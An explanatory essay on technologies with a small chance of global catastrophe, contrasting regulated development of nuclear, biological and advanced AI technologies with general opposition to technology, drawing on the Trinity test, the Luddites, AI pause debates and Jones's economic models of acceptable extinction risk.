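# Regulated development of technologies with a small chance of catastrophe, and how it differs from opposition to technology

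## What are low-probability catastrophic technologies, and what can a society do about them?

A low-probability catastrophic technology will very probably do no worldwide harm and may do a great deal of good, but it carries a small chance of killing much of humanity or ending civilization. Common examples are nuclear technology, engineered pathogens, particle colliders and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A newer one is mirror life, hypothetical microbes that biologists might build from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells. One school of thought holds that societies should develop such technologies deliberately, under binding conditions meant to keep the chance of disaster low, while welcoming most other technology. People often confuse this policy, regulated development, with hostility to technology in general.

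### The fear before the Trinity test

On July 16, 1945, the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, exploded its first device in the New Mexico desert in a test codenamed Trinity. Three years earlier, some of the project's physicists had worried that such an explosion might set fire to the air.

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, and for an instant it is so hot that light nuclei nearby might fuse, which also releases energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if two nitrogen nuclei fused and heated their neighbors enough to fuse as well, the reaction might spread through all of the air. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took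 a train from California to discuss the worry with his superior, Arthur Compton. They concluded that they needed further experiments.

The calculation compares the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The burning can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Hans Bethe, who became head of the theory division, made a first estimate in 1942 and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then did a more detailed calculation. Where the physicists lacked a number, they used the most dangerous value that theory allowed. Even at more than a hundred times the bomb's expected starting temperature, the calculated losses were about 60 times larger than the gains.

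But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the project went ahead on a result that rested on theory alone. Before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash last longer than expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report in 1946. They concluded that a chain reaction in the air was not to be expected, but added that the lack of experimental data made further work "highly desirable". Wiescher and Langanke report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to get the data, and that the measurements showed nitrogen fuses even less readily than the three had assumed.

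In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the Manhattan Project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure came out slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints a rebuttal by Bethe, who wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball doubts how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Probably no physicist on the project calculated the famous figure.

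Bethe was right that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere, so the only probability anyone could have assigned to that outcome was the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with later bombs, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

### Baum's dilemma

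In *The Great Downside Dilemma for Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, describes a choice between using a technology that could cause a disaster civilization may not survive and living without its benefits. His first historical case is the Trinity nuclear test. Baum compares the dilemma to being offered a million dollars to play Russian roulette. Most people would decline, but someone who is broke and has an illness they cannot afford to treat might not, and Baum does not think that person would necessarily be wrong. The decision therefore depends on how bad life is without the technology as well as on the size of the risk.

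Stratospheric geoengineering could prevent one catastrophe but cause another. It involves spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet. It looks cheap and feasible, and without it, some warming scenarios would make much of the Earth's land too hot and humid for people to cool themselves by sweating. But the particles fall out within about five to ten years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were still struggling with the first disaster, and Baum thinks the combination could conceivably end in extinction. In 2014, Baum saw no good answer yet to whether the world should use geoengineering. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions would make either choice less painful.

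Most technologies don't pose this dilemma. Baum's examples are bicycles and other sustainable design, fusion power, and space colonization, which can have drawbacks but add little to the risk of losing civilization.

### The terms

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilization worldwide. Forecasters often set the threshold at a tenth of the population dying within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity later recovered.

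*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Baum imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI capable across a wide range of domains) with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population at the same quality of life. With 8 billion people alive today, the expected population after launch is half of zero plus half of 16 billion, or 8 billion. If the chance of doubling is 51%, the expected population rises to 8.16 billion. A planner who cared only about expected population would then launch the AGI, but Baum leaves open whether humanity should.

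The *hazard rate* is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet occurred. Small yearly hazards add up. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, which leaves a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. The total is slightly below 10% because each year's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already occurred. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 63%.

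Baum cites a risk analysis that put the yearly chance of nuclear war in the same range, 0.1% to 1%, and concludes that war is virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. At 1% a year, the chance of war passes 95% after about 300 years. At 0.1%, that takes about 3,000 years. Any constant yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its yearly risk falls toward zero fast enough that the sum over all future years is finite. For example, a risk of 0.1% a year that halved every century would leave about an 82% chance of never having the catastrophe.

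*State risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. *Transition risk* is a one-off risk from passing from one technological condition to another. The entry *State vs. step risk* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Keeping nuclear arsenals is a state risk. If the chance of war is 0.1% a year, it reaches 4.9% over fifty years and 9.5% over a hundred, so giving up the arsenals sooner lowers the total risk. The Trinity nuclear test was a transition risk. If switching on a new machine carries a 1% chance of disaster, waiting ten years does not by itself change the figure, though checking the calculations in that time might. Ten such machines, each with its own 1% risk, carry a combined risk of 9.6%, however quickly they arrive.

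All of this assumes that somebody can estimate the probabilities. When nobody can, the situation is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. Drawing a black ball from an urn that holds one black ball and 99 white ones is a 1% risk. If the urn holds 100 balls in unknown proportions, the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 100%. Bostrom has likened invention to drawing from an urn whose contents nobody knows. Sending radio messages to extraterrestrials is close to a pure case of Knightian uncertainty, because there is no record of past encounters from which to estimate how one would go.

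### How small is "small"?

The estimates in the table differ enormously in size and in how much evidence supports them. The collider figure is an upper bound that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, calculated in 1999 for a new American machine. Most of the others come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and experts on the various dangers. The figure for extinction by an engineered pathogen appears in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis that reuses the tournament's pandemic forecasts.

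| Event | Probability | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Collider accident that destroys the Earth | Below 1 in 50 million over ten years of running | CERN physicists |
| Human extinction from natural causes | Below 1 in 870,000 per year | Historical data cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
| Human extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% by 2100 | Superforecasters |
| Engineered pathogen kills over a tenth of humanity | 0.8% by 2100 | Superforecasters |
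| Nuclear weapons kill over a tenth of humanity | 4% by 2100 | Superforecasters |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2.1% by 2100 | Superforecasters |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 12% by 2100 | Experts |

The rows cover different time spans, so they are only roughly comparable, but the last figure is about six million times the first. An argument that holds for a 12% chance may not hold for a chance of one in 50 million.

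Many people who want limits on AI reject the label "low-probability." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Baum wrote in 2014 that AGI and geoengineering came with "much higher probabilities of catastrophe" than the historical cases. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI figures predate almost every system now in use. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely can argue for limits as they would for anything else likely to kill people, without a special theory of small probabilities.

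### The range of policies

A society has more options than the two Baum considers, using a technology or not using it. The loosest is free development, with no binding conditions aimed at the catastrophic risk. Sending messages to extraterrestrials is an example, since no binding international rule governs it. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message to a star cluster 25,000 light years away, and others have since sent messages to closer stars. The senders went ahead without knowing whether it was safe.

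Regulated development means work continues under binding conditions meant to keep the chance of catastrophe low. Bostrom's proposal for advanced AI is a strict version. According to Goertzel (2015), an AI developer who reviewed *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wants the field heavily regulated and perhaps confined to a small set of government-approved researchers.

A conditional moratorium halts one line of work until stated conditions are met. Baum reports a controversial argument that nobody should send high-power messages into space until humanity better understands the risks. If the condition is worded so vaguely that nobody can say what would count as understanding the risks, the halt may never end.

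Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a particular technology or field of research at all. Baum thinks society should relinquish geoengineering if civilization could survive the worst of ordinary warming, however painful, but would collapse when the flights that spread cooling particles stopped. How much a society gives up through relinquishment depends on what else uses the same underlying technology. Giving up one method of cooling the planet doesn't affect the rest of the economy, but giving up AGI by giving up its precursors could mean losing much of modern computing.

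A person can take a different one of these four positions on each technology. Baum would keep funding fusion research but might forgo geoengineering. People who oppose technology in general, by contrast, reject all or most technological progress. The American anarcho-primitivist John Zerzan, for example, thinks humanity went wrong with the invention of farming, so a lower estimate of the chance of a collider accident or an engineered plague would not change his mind.

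## How does limiting a few technologies differ from opposing technology?

The anarchist writer John Zerzan wants humanity to give up farming. Few people who have resisted technology have gone nearly that far. The Luddites, the most famous of them, broke certain machines and left others in the same house intact.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who wrecked machinery between 1811 and 1816 and signed their threats with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The movement began among Nottinghamshire stocking makers, who rented their knitting frames and earned a set price per piece. According to *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006), they had three complaints: employers were cutting the price per piece, outsiders had drawn too many people into the trade by buying frames to rent out, and some employers had begun using wide frames to knit flat cloth, which they cut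 up and sewed into cheap stockings. Knitters had long used the same wide frames to make pantaloons without objection.

The attacks followed the complaints fairly closely. Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold pulled the wires out of the offending frames, which stopped the work without lasting damage. That November, a party stormed a house in Bulwell, lost a man to gunfire, and smashed all the wide frames but none of the standard ones. In a declaration of January 1, 1812, reprinted in *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, the knitters listed the frames they would break: those that made "spurious articles", those whose owners paid less than the agreed rates, and those whose owners paid in anything but coin.

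The Luddites didn't always keep to the list. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes a reward poster from the same month about five frames that masked men destroyed even though the owner was paying full price. But a Nottingham magistrate, writing that February, attributed most of the violence to anger at employers who underpaid.

In Yorkshire, by contrast, skilled men called croppers finished woollen cloth with hand shears, and the new shearing frames would have ended their trade whatever wages the owners paid. Randall describes this conflict as much more directly one of man against machine. Even so, the croppers were fighting the machines that replaced them. Randall regards the modern meaning of "Luddite", someone blindly hostile to technology and change, as largely a Victorian invention.

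The knitters also asked Parliament to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. By then Parliament had made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

### Objections to technology as a whole

In *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*, the psychologist Chellis Glendinning (1990) claimed the Luddites' name for a much broader cause. She writes that neo-Luddites are "not anti-technology", since making tools is part of being human. They oppose technologies that destroy lives and communities, and those that come from a worldview that treats efficiency and material gain as the purpose of life. She argues, for example, that television breaks up family conversation and gives corporations a way to shape what people think.

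In the manifesto, Glendinning proposes dismantling six kinds of technology: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer. The replacements would be solar, wind and water power run by local communities, organic farming, and tools simple enough for their users to understand. Glendinning (2012) later recalled the period as one "far more given to bold language", so perhaps the list should not be read as a literal policy proposal. Still, a society without synthetic chemicals, computers or electromagnetic devices would have given up most of what engineers have built since about 1850. Glendinning also argues that regulating or eliminating individual items, such as pesticides or nuclear weapons, would not be enough, because the worldview that produced them would produce more.

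Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, had already developed this idea most fully. He defined "technique" as all the methods, in every field of activity, that people arrive at by reason and that are the most efficient available (quoted in P2P Foundation, *Technological Society*). Technique can include management routines and election campaigns as well as engines. Ellul (1980) argues in *The Technological System* that these methods link up into a system that keeps expanding and tends to replace the natural surroundings people used to live in.

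The harm Ellul describes is that people already adapt themselves to whatever is efficient. He wasn't predicting a disaster, and in the same book he flatly rejects lurid pictures of the technological future such as the one in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*. A law against one dangerous machine would do little to prevent that harm. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* includes a passage concluding that particular choices no longer matter much and that people need to change their values as a whole.

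### Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a career programmer and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He asked humanity to give up the most dangerous work in three fields: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines.

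Joy's reason was that an engineered germ or a self-copying machine could multiply by itself, whereas a nuclear bomb explodes once. Building a bomb also takes rare materials and a large government program, but Joy expected that small groups, or even individuals, would one day be able to make such a germ or machine with little more than the right knowledge.

Joy falls between Glendinning and the people who want limits on a single technology. He feared a catastrophe, he granted that the three fields might cure most diseases, and his model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. But he wanted to limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge across three whole fields, which cover a great deal of research. One of them, genetic engineering, has since produced the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. Joy didn't say how much of each field would have to be given up, or what discovery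 would let the work resume.

Joy also reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people in a campaign against industrial society. The passage describes humanity drifting into such dependence on machines that it can no longer switch them off. Joy called the bombings criminally insane, but he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer the argument. Someone who opposes technology in general and a worried engineer can therefore share a premise but disagree about what to do. Kaczynski wanted to bring down the whole industrial system, while Joy wanted to keep most of it.

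### The selective position

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments everywhere to stop the development of more advanced AI. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They would let informed customers risk their own lives on a mad invention. They also approve of London having burned coal to industrialize, though the smoke killed bystanders, because the city ended up better off.

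Yudkowsky and Soares object to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, because of the number of people at stake. They treat a gamble with the whole species as different from an inventor's gamble with their own life, their customers' lives, or the lives of strangers. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that governments regulate technology too heavily in many cases, such as American housing and nuclear power. They think the Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones.

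Supporters of limits on AI often compare themselves to people who worry about bridge safety, who want bridges to stay up and don't oppose building them. The comparison suits regulated development better than a ban, since it assumes that engineers will go on building. Engineers know how to calculate the load a bridge can carry, and if one collapses, it kills the people on it but everyone else can learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and that nobody would survive the first failure.

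Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that choosing among technologies is ordinary behavior. She writes that leaving a world-destroying machine out of one's technological utopia is about as Luddite as leaving out radioactive toothpaste. In everyday speech, a Luddite opposes progress when it comes as technology. Grace points out that the sensible opposite is to favor progress, not to favor all technology whether or not it brings progress. Her argument depends, as she says, on the machine being that dangerous. Someone who puts the danger near zero would think the utopia was missing a valuable machine.

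Jason Crawford, a writer who promotes technological progress, treats safety as one of its achievements in his Roots of Progress essay *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals. Technicians used early X-ray machines without shielding, and many had to have their hands amputated. Industry at that time learned from its accidents, which worked but meant that people had to get hurt first. During the twentieth century, people began to demand testing in advance for drugs, buildings and eventually self-driving cars. Crawford thinks this demand is rational, because a new danger stands out more once ordinary life has become safe. The case for testing in advance gets stronger as the possible accident gets bigger, and an accident that killed everyone would leave no one to learn from it.

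Crawford does not want to slow AI down. He thinks an obsession with safety has stunted nuclear power and delayed medical treatments, and he wants people to identify risks so that they can build safer technology rather than stop building it. Grace tentatively favors some slowing, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt. They disagree sharply about policy, but all of them expect technology to make the future better, which neither Glendinning nor Ellul did.

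### Telling the positions apart

Both Glendinning and Yudkowsky deny being against technology, so a denial settles nothing. Four questions are more useful.

Limiting a few technologies differs from opposing technology in whether the objection is to one technology or to many. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* uses the energy debate to show how much this matters. It divides environmentalists into people who want society to use less energy, people who want abundant energy from another source, and people who accept fossil fuels but want them cleaner. All of them might join the same protest against a coal plant, but if an engineer offered them cheap fusion power, only those who want less energy would have a reason to refuse. Similarly, Baum would keep funding fusion research, while Glendinning lists fusion among the technologies that modern people have to endure.

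Some objections to a technology rest on the risk of catastrophe, and others on the threat to a way of life. Someone who fears an engineered plague has no remaining complaint about a laboratory that cannot cause one, but a knitter who was losing his living to a wide frame would not have cared that the frame was safe. Ellul would also still have his complaint if a technology passed every safety test. Objections about a way of life are no less legitimate. The knitters had a real grievance, and Grace wonders in a footnote whether the original Luddites were wrong to want to avoid the changes they faced. But such objections call for different remedies, such as wage laws.

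Asking whether someone counts a technology's benefits doesn't cleanly separate people who would limit a few technologies from people who oppose technology, because opponents may count them too. Glendinning asks what society gains from a technology as well as what it loses, and who loses it. Jerry Mander, another neo-Luddite, considered the benefits and found them missing. He told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that technology had promised peace, universal health, equality and leisure for a hundred years, and asked whether it had delivered. A more revealing question is whether any benefit, however large, could change the person's mind.

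One test of a limit is whether it specifies what evidence would lift it, and the Nottinghamshire Luddites do surprisingly well on this test. Randall reports that in late 1811 the workmen published a list of the employers who had agreed to pay more, clearly implying that those employers' knitting frames were now safe. Other employers therefore knew exactly how to protect their own. Glendinning asks for a new worldview, and nobody could verify that this change had happened.

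The Luddites of Nottinghamshire therefore wanted a narrow limit to protect their livelihoods, with a clear way to end it. They resemble the people who now want to limit one technology more than they resemble the people who took their name.

### Three disputes over AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. They acknowledge that AI tools may greatly improve health and prosperity. This is a conditional moratorium on one line of work, and by most of the four questions it is far from general opposition to technology.

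But besides extinction, the signers name economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, which can harm people without any catastrophe. Public support also doesn't necessarily depend on safety. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, but most voters still opposed it because they expected to lose their jobs, the prohibition would stay in force for much the same reason that the croppers wanted to get rid of the shearing frames.

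Yudkowsky and Soares have a less mixed motive for their proposed ban, the survival of the species, but they are less definite about when the ban would end. In their answer on stopping a technology in *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that the ban would leave people with today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and that medical AI could continue under supervision if it did not become dangerously general. They would like humanity to have the benefits of superintelligence eventually, once it has found a way to reach it that doesn't kill everyone. They do not say there what would count as having found such a way.

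A ban on building more capable AI systems could also restrict other computing. Governments would have to make sure that nobody was using AI chips to build such systems. The ban could be narrow if inspectors could reliably tell how chips were being used, but otherwise officials might have to shut down a lot of harmless work to be sure of stopping the dangerous kind.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, did not distinguish fear of AI from opposition to technology. In January 2016, ITIF (2016) announced that its annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas had gone to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, among them Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. They received 27% of a public vote, ahead of nine other nominees, including campaigners against killer robots, states that limited automatic license plate readers, and governments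 that protected taxi drivers from car-sharing. ITIF (2015) had described all ten nominees as "neo-Luddism in action".

That list mixes weapons policy, privacy and the protection of incumbent businesses, and most of it has nothing to do with rejecting technology. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, the 2014 winners were state governments that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Such laws protect dealers by making people buy electric cars through them.

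ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk did. But he argued that frightening stories would alarm the public and policymakers and reduce support for research. This is a fair kind of objection, since a person with narrow aims can have broad effects. His forecast has been poor, however. Investment in AI has grown to many times its 2015 level, and Musk and others who voiced the fear helped found some of the companies that received that money.

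### Can the distinction hold in practice?

Most political movements include people with different objections. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* covers both campaigners for a pause and local opponents of data centers, many of whom have environmental worries. PauseAI, which wants governments to halt work on the most powerful systems, objected to the label "anti-AI", and Transformer corrected the article to clarify that not all the groups oppose every form of AI. But the campaigners have good reason to seek allies with other motives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the AI safety field may not reach its goals unless it draws in a wider public.

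Broader support can change what a movement demands. Randall describes Luddism as a shifting mixture of wage dispute, radical politics and revolutionary plotting. Neither of the two men who died attacking a Yorkshire mill worked in the wool trade. The Luddites there first threatened employers, then the local authorities, and then the whole political system. A campaign against one dangerous technology could similarly widen its targets if most of its new members dislike the entire industry.

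A supporter of narrow limits can answer that governments enforce the text of a law, not the feelings of the people who demanded it, so a ban on one class of experiment stays limited to that class. This holds as long as someone makes sure the law is drafted narrowly. Grace argues that regulators who want to slow AI don't need to understand it, because clumsy rules will slow it anyway. She may be right, but this helps the case for narrow limits less than her point about toothpaste does, because clumsy rules also slow medical software and other harmless uses that supporters of narrow limits promise to leave alone.

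An open-ended ban is harder to distinguish from opposition to a technology, because it may never end. PauseAI would lift its ban once people know how to build "provably safe" AI and have it under democratic control, according to its *FAQ*. If nobody can ever prove that such a system is safe, the ban is permanent, and a company that wanted to build one would be no better off than if PauseAI opposed the technology outright. Grace accepts that a halt could be permanent for a system that is dangerous by its nature, but she finds it hard to believe that AI research would never restart and expects delays to be finite by default. Crawford worries about an indefinite delay, and gives nuclear power as his example of a field where regulators approved nothing and progress stalled for decades.

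Even a permanent ban on one technology leaves all the others, but society could still lose a lot if much of its future progress would have come through the banned one. Superintelligence may be such a case, because many of its supporters expect it to do most of the inventing once it exists. AI Impacts replies that people can work directly on disease, energy and space travel, and questions whether building a general intelligence first is the best way to make progress on them. Narrower AI, which none of these groups would ban, could speed up that work. But if only a superintelligence could cure aging, the ban would sacrifice far more than its supporters usually acknowledge.

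The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the distinction is false. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he lists "existential risk", along with sustainability and tech ethics, among the names for what he describes as a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. He argues that slowing AI causes deaths it could have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of murder. In an essay a few months earlier, he divided advocates of AI regulation into sincere believers and opportunists who stood to profit from rules that kept out competitors.

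Crawford, who wants AI developed, agrees with part of this. The Roots of Progress essay concedes that opponents of new technologies often invoke safety, as in the 1820s, when a critic of the railways hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. PauseAI answers the suspicion about profit by pointing out that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others were warning about AI in the 2000s, when they had no product to protect, and that OpenAI did not mention the danger of extinction on its company blog until May 2023. These dates show that the companies did not invent the argument, but a company could still be using it now to hold back competitors, a problem that arises with every kind of safety rule.

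The suspicion of a hidden hatred of technology is easier to check. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for nuclear power plants and faster drug approval, which someone using safety as a cover for that hatred would be unlikely to do. They also remark that some of these views are unpopular with the readers they expect. Even if their motive were bad, the danger could still be real. Andreessen's more substantial claim is that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems technology creates. History supports him on car crashes and X-ray burns. His claim fails only for an accident so large that nobody is left to invent the remedy, which is the kind of accident the selective position is about.

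## When are the benefits worth a small chance of catastrophe?

Someone who wants to limit only technologies that could end civilization still has to decide how much risk is too much. Allowing no risk would forbid almost everything, since no physicist can put the chance of an unforeseen disaster at exactly zero. Economists instead start with what people already pay to avoid small risks of death.

### The price of a one-in-a-million risk

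If an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. The actual number would almost certainly be zero, and otherwise it would be 8 billion.

Economists compare those deaths with the benefits using the *value of a statistical life*, the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US government uses about that figure when it sets health and safety rules, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed the Stanford economist Charles Jones.

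At that price, each person would pay a millionth of $10 million, or $10, to stop the experiment, so it is worth running if its benefits exceed $10 per person. Total payments would be $80 billion worldwide, but this estimate is too high because $10 million is an American figure and people in poorer countries can afford to pay less. For a collider accident with a chance below 1 in 50 million, the same calculation gives at most 160 expected deaths and a payment of at most 20 cents per person.

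The method fails when the risk is large. By its reckoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year, and avoiding certain death would be worth $10 million, which hardly anyone could pay. Large benefits are also a problem, because an extra dollar means less to someone who is already rich. Weighing a large risk against a large benefit requires a model that values lives and money together.

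### Jones's stopping rule

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow very fast but might kill everyone. A planner who cares equally about all people chooses only how many years, T, to run it.

Consumption per person, c, starts at c₀ and grows at a rate g, so after T years it is c₀e^(gT). The hazard rate is δ, so the chance that humanity survives T years is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume at the new level forever. Let u(c) be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year at consumption c, and let death count as zero. The planner then chooses T to maximize

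e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the length of the future multiply the gains and the losses equally, so they drop out. Running the AI slightly longer loses expected utility at the rate δ × u(c), because everyone might die. It gains utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the loss has grown as large as the gain, which happens when

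v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life, $10 million. A 40-year-old American may have 40 years left, so each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so g/δ is 10. In the first year, the expected loss from running it is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner starts running the AI. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable and v rises. The planner stops when v reaches 10.

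How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. v then equals a constant plus the natural logarithm of consumption, so raising v from 6 to 10 means multiplying consumption by e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a 1-in-3 chance of human extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards.

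At a risk aversion of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before. If c is consumption relative to today's level, v equals 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6. The expected loss in the first year would be 12% and the gain 10%, so the planner never starts, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both hazard rates. Nobody knows the real rate to within a factor of two, and in this model doubling it from 1% to 2% changes the planner's choice from forty years of AI to none.

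The rule's answer also depends on how much a person consumes. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5, and would want to start the AI even at the 2% risk. Most people in the world consume less than that. A cautious policy may therefore suit the rich better than the poor, if the poor share in the growth.

### Why longer lives change the answer

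At a risk aversion of 2, well-being has a maximum, and in Jones's numbers the average American already has six-sevenths of it. Even unlimited wealth could therefore raise well-being by only a sixth. If the economy would otherwise stand still, a planner would accept at most a 1-in-7 (14.3%) chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. Ordinary growth would bring half of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%.

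That figure comes from a second version of the model, in which the planner faces a single risk when switching the AI on. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and doubled lifespans |
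|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Doubling lifespans matters far more than unlimited wealth to anyone with a risk aversion of 2 or more, because there is a limit to how much well-being extra consumption can add, while an extra year of life adds a full year of well-being. An individual in this model also doesn't care whether death comes from cancer or from an AI, so a fall in the first danger can make up for a rise in the second. Supporters of a particle collider cannot use this argument to justify a large risk, because nobody expects a collider to double human lifespans.

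Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on what AI provides. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the planner cares more about the future, because a long future is at stake. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simple version from Jones, a planner who adds up all years of life would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. This holds only if lifespans would never improve without the AI. If ordinary medicine would double them within 200 years, people born after that would gain no extra years from the AI, but extinction could still prevent them from being born.

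Jones also points out that the model treats a tenth of humanity dying as no better than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and for them the figures in the table are too high.

### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. It uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a rough guide. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output, mostly by staying at home, when faced with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount, but the response to the pandemic shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a fairly small chance of death.

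In his main case, he assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Also counting one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP a year.

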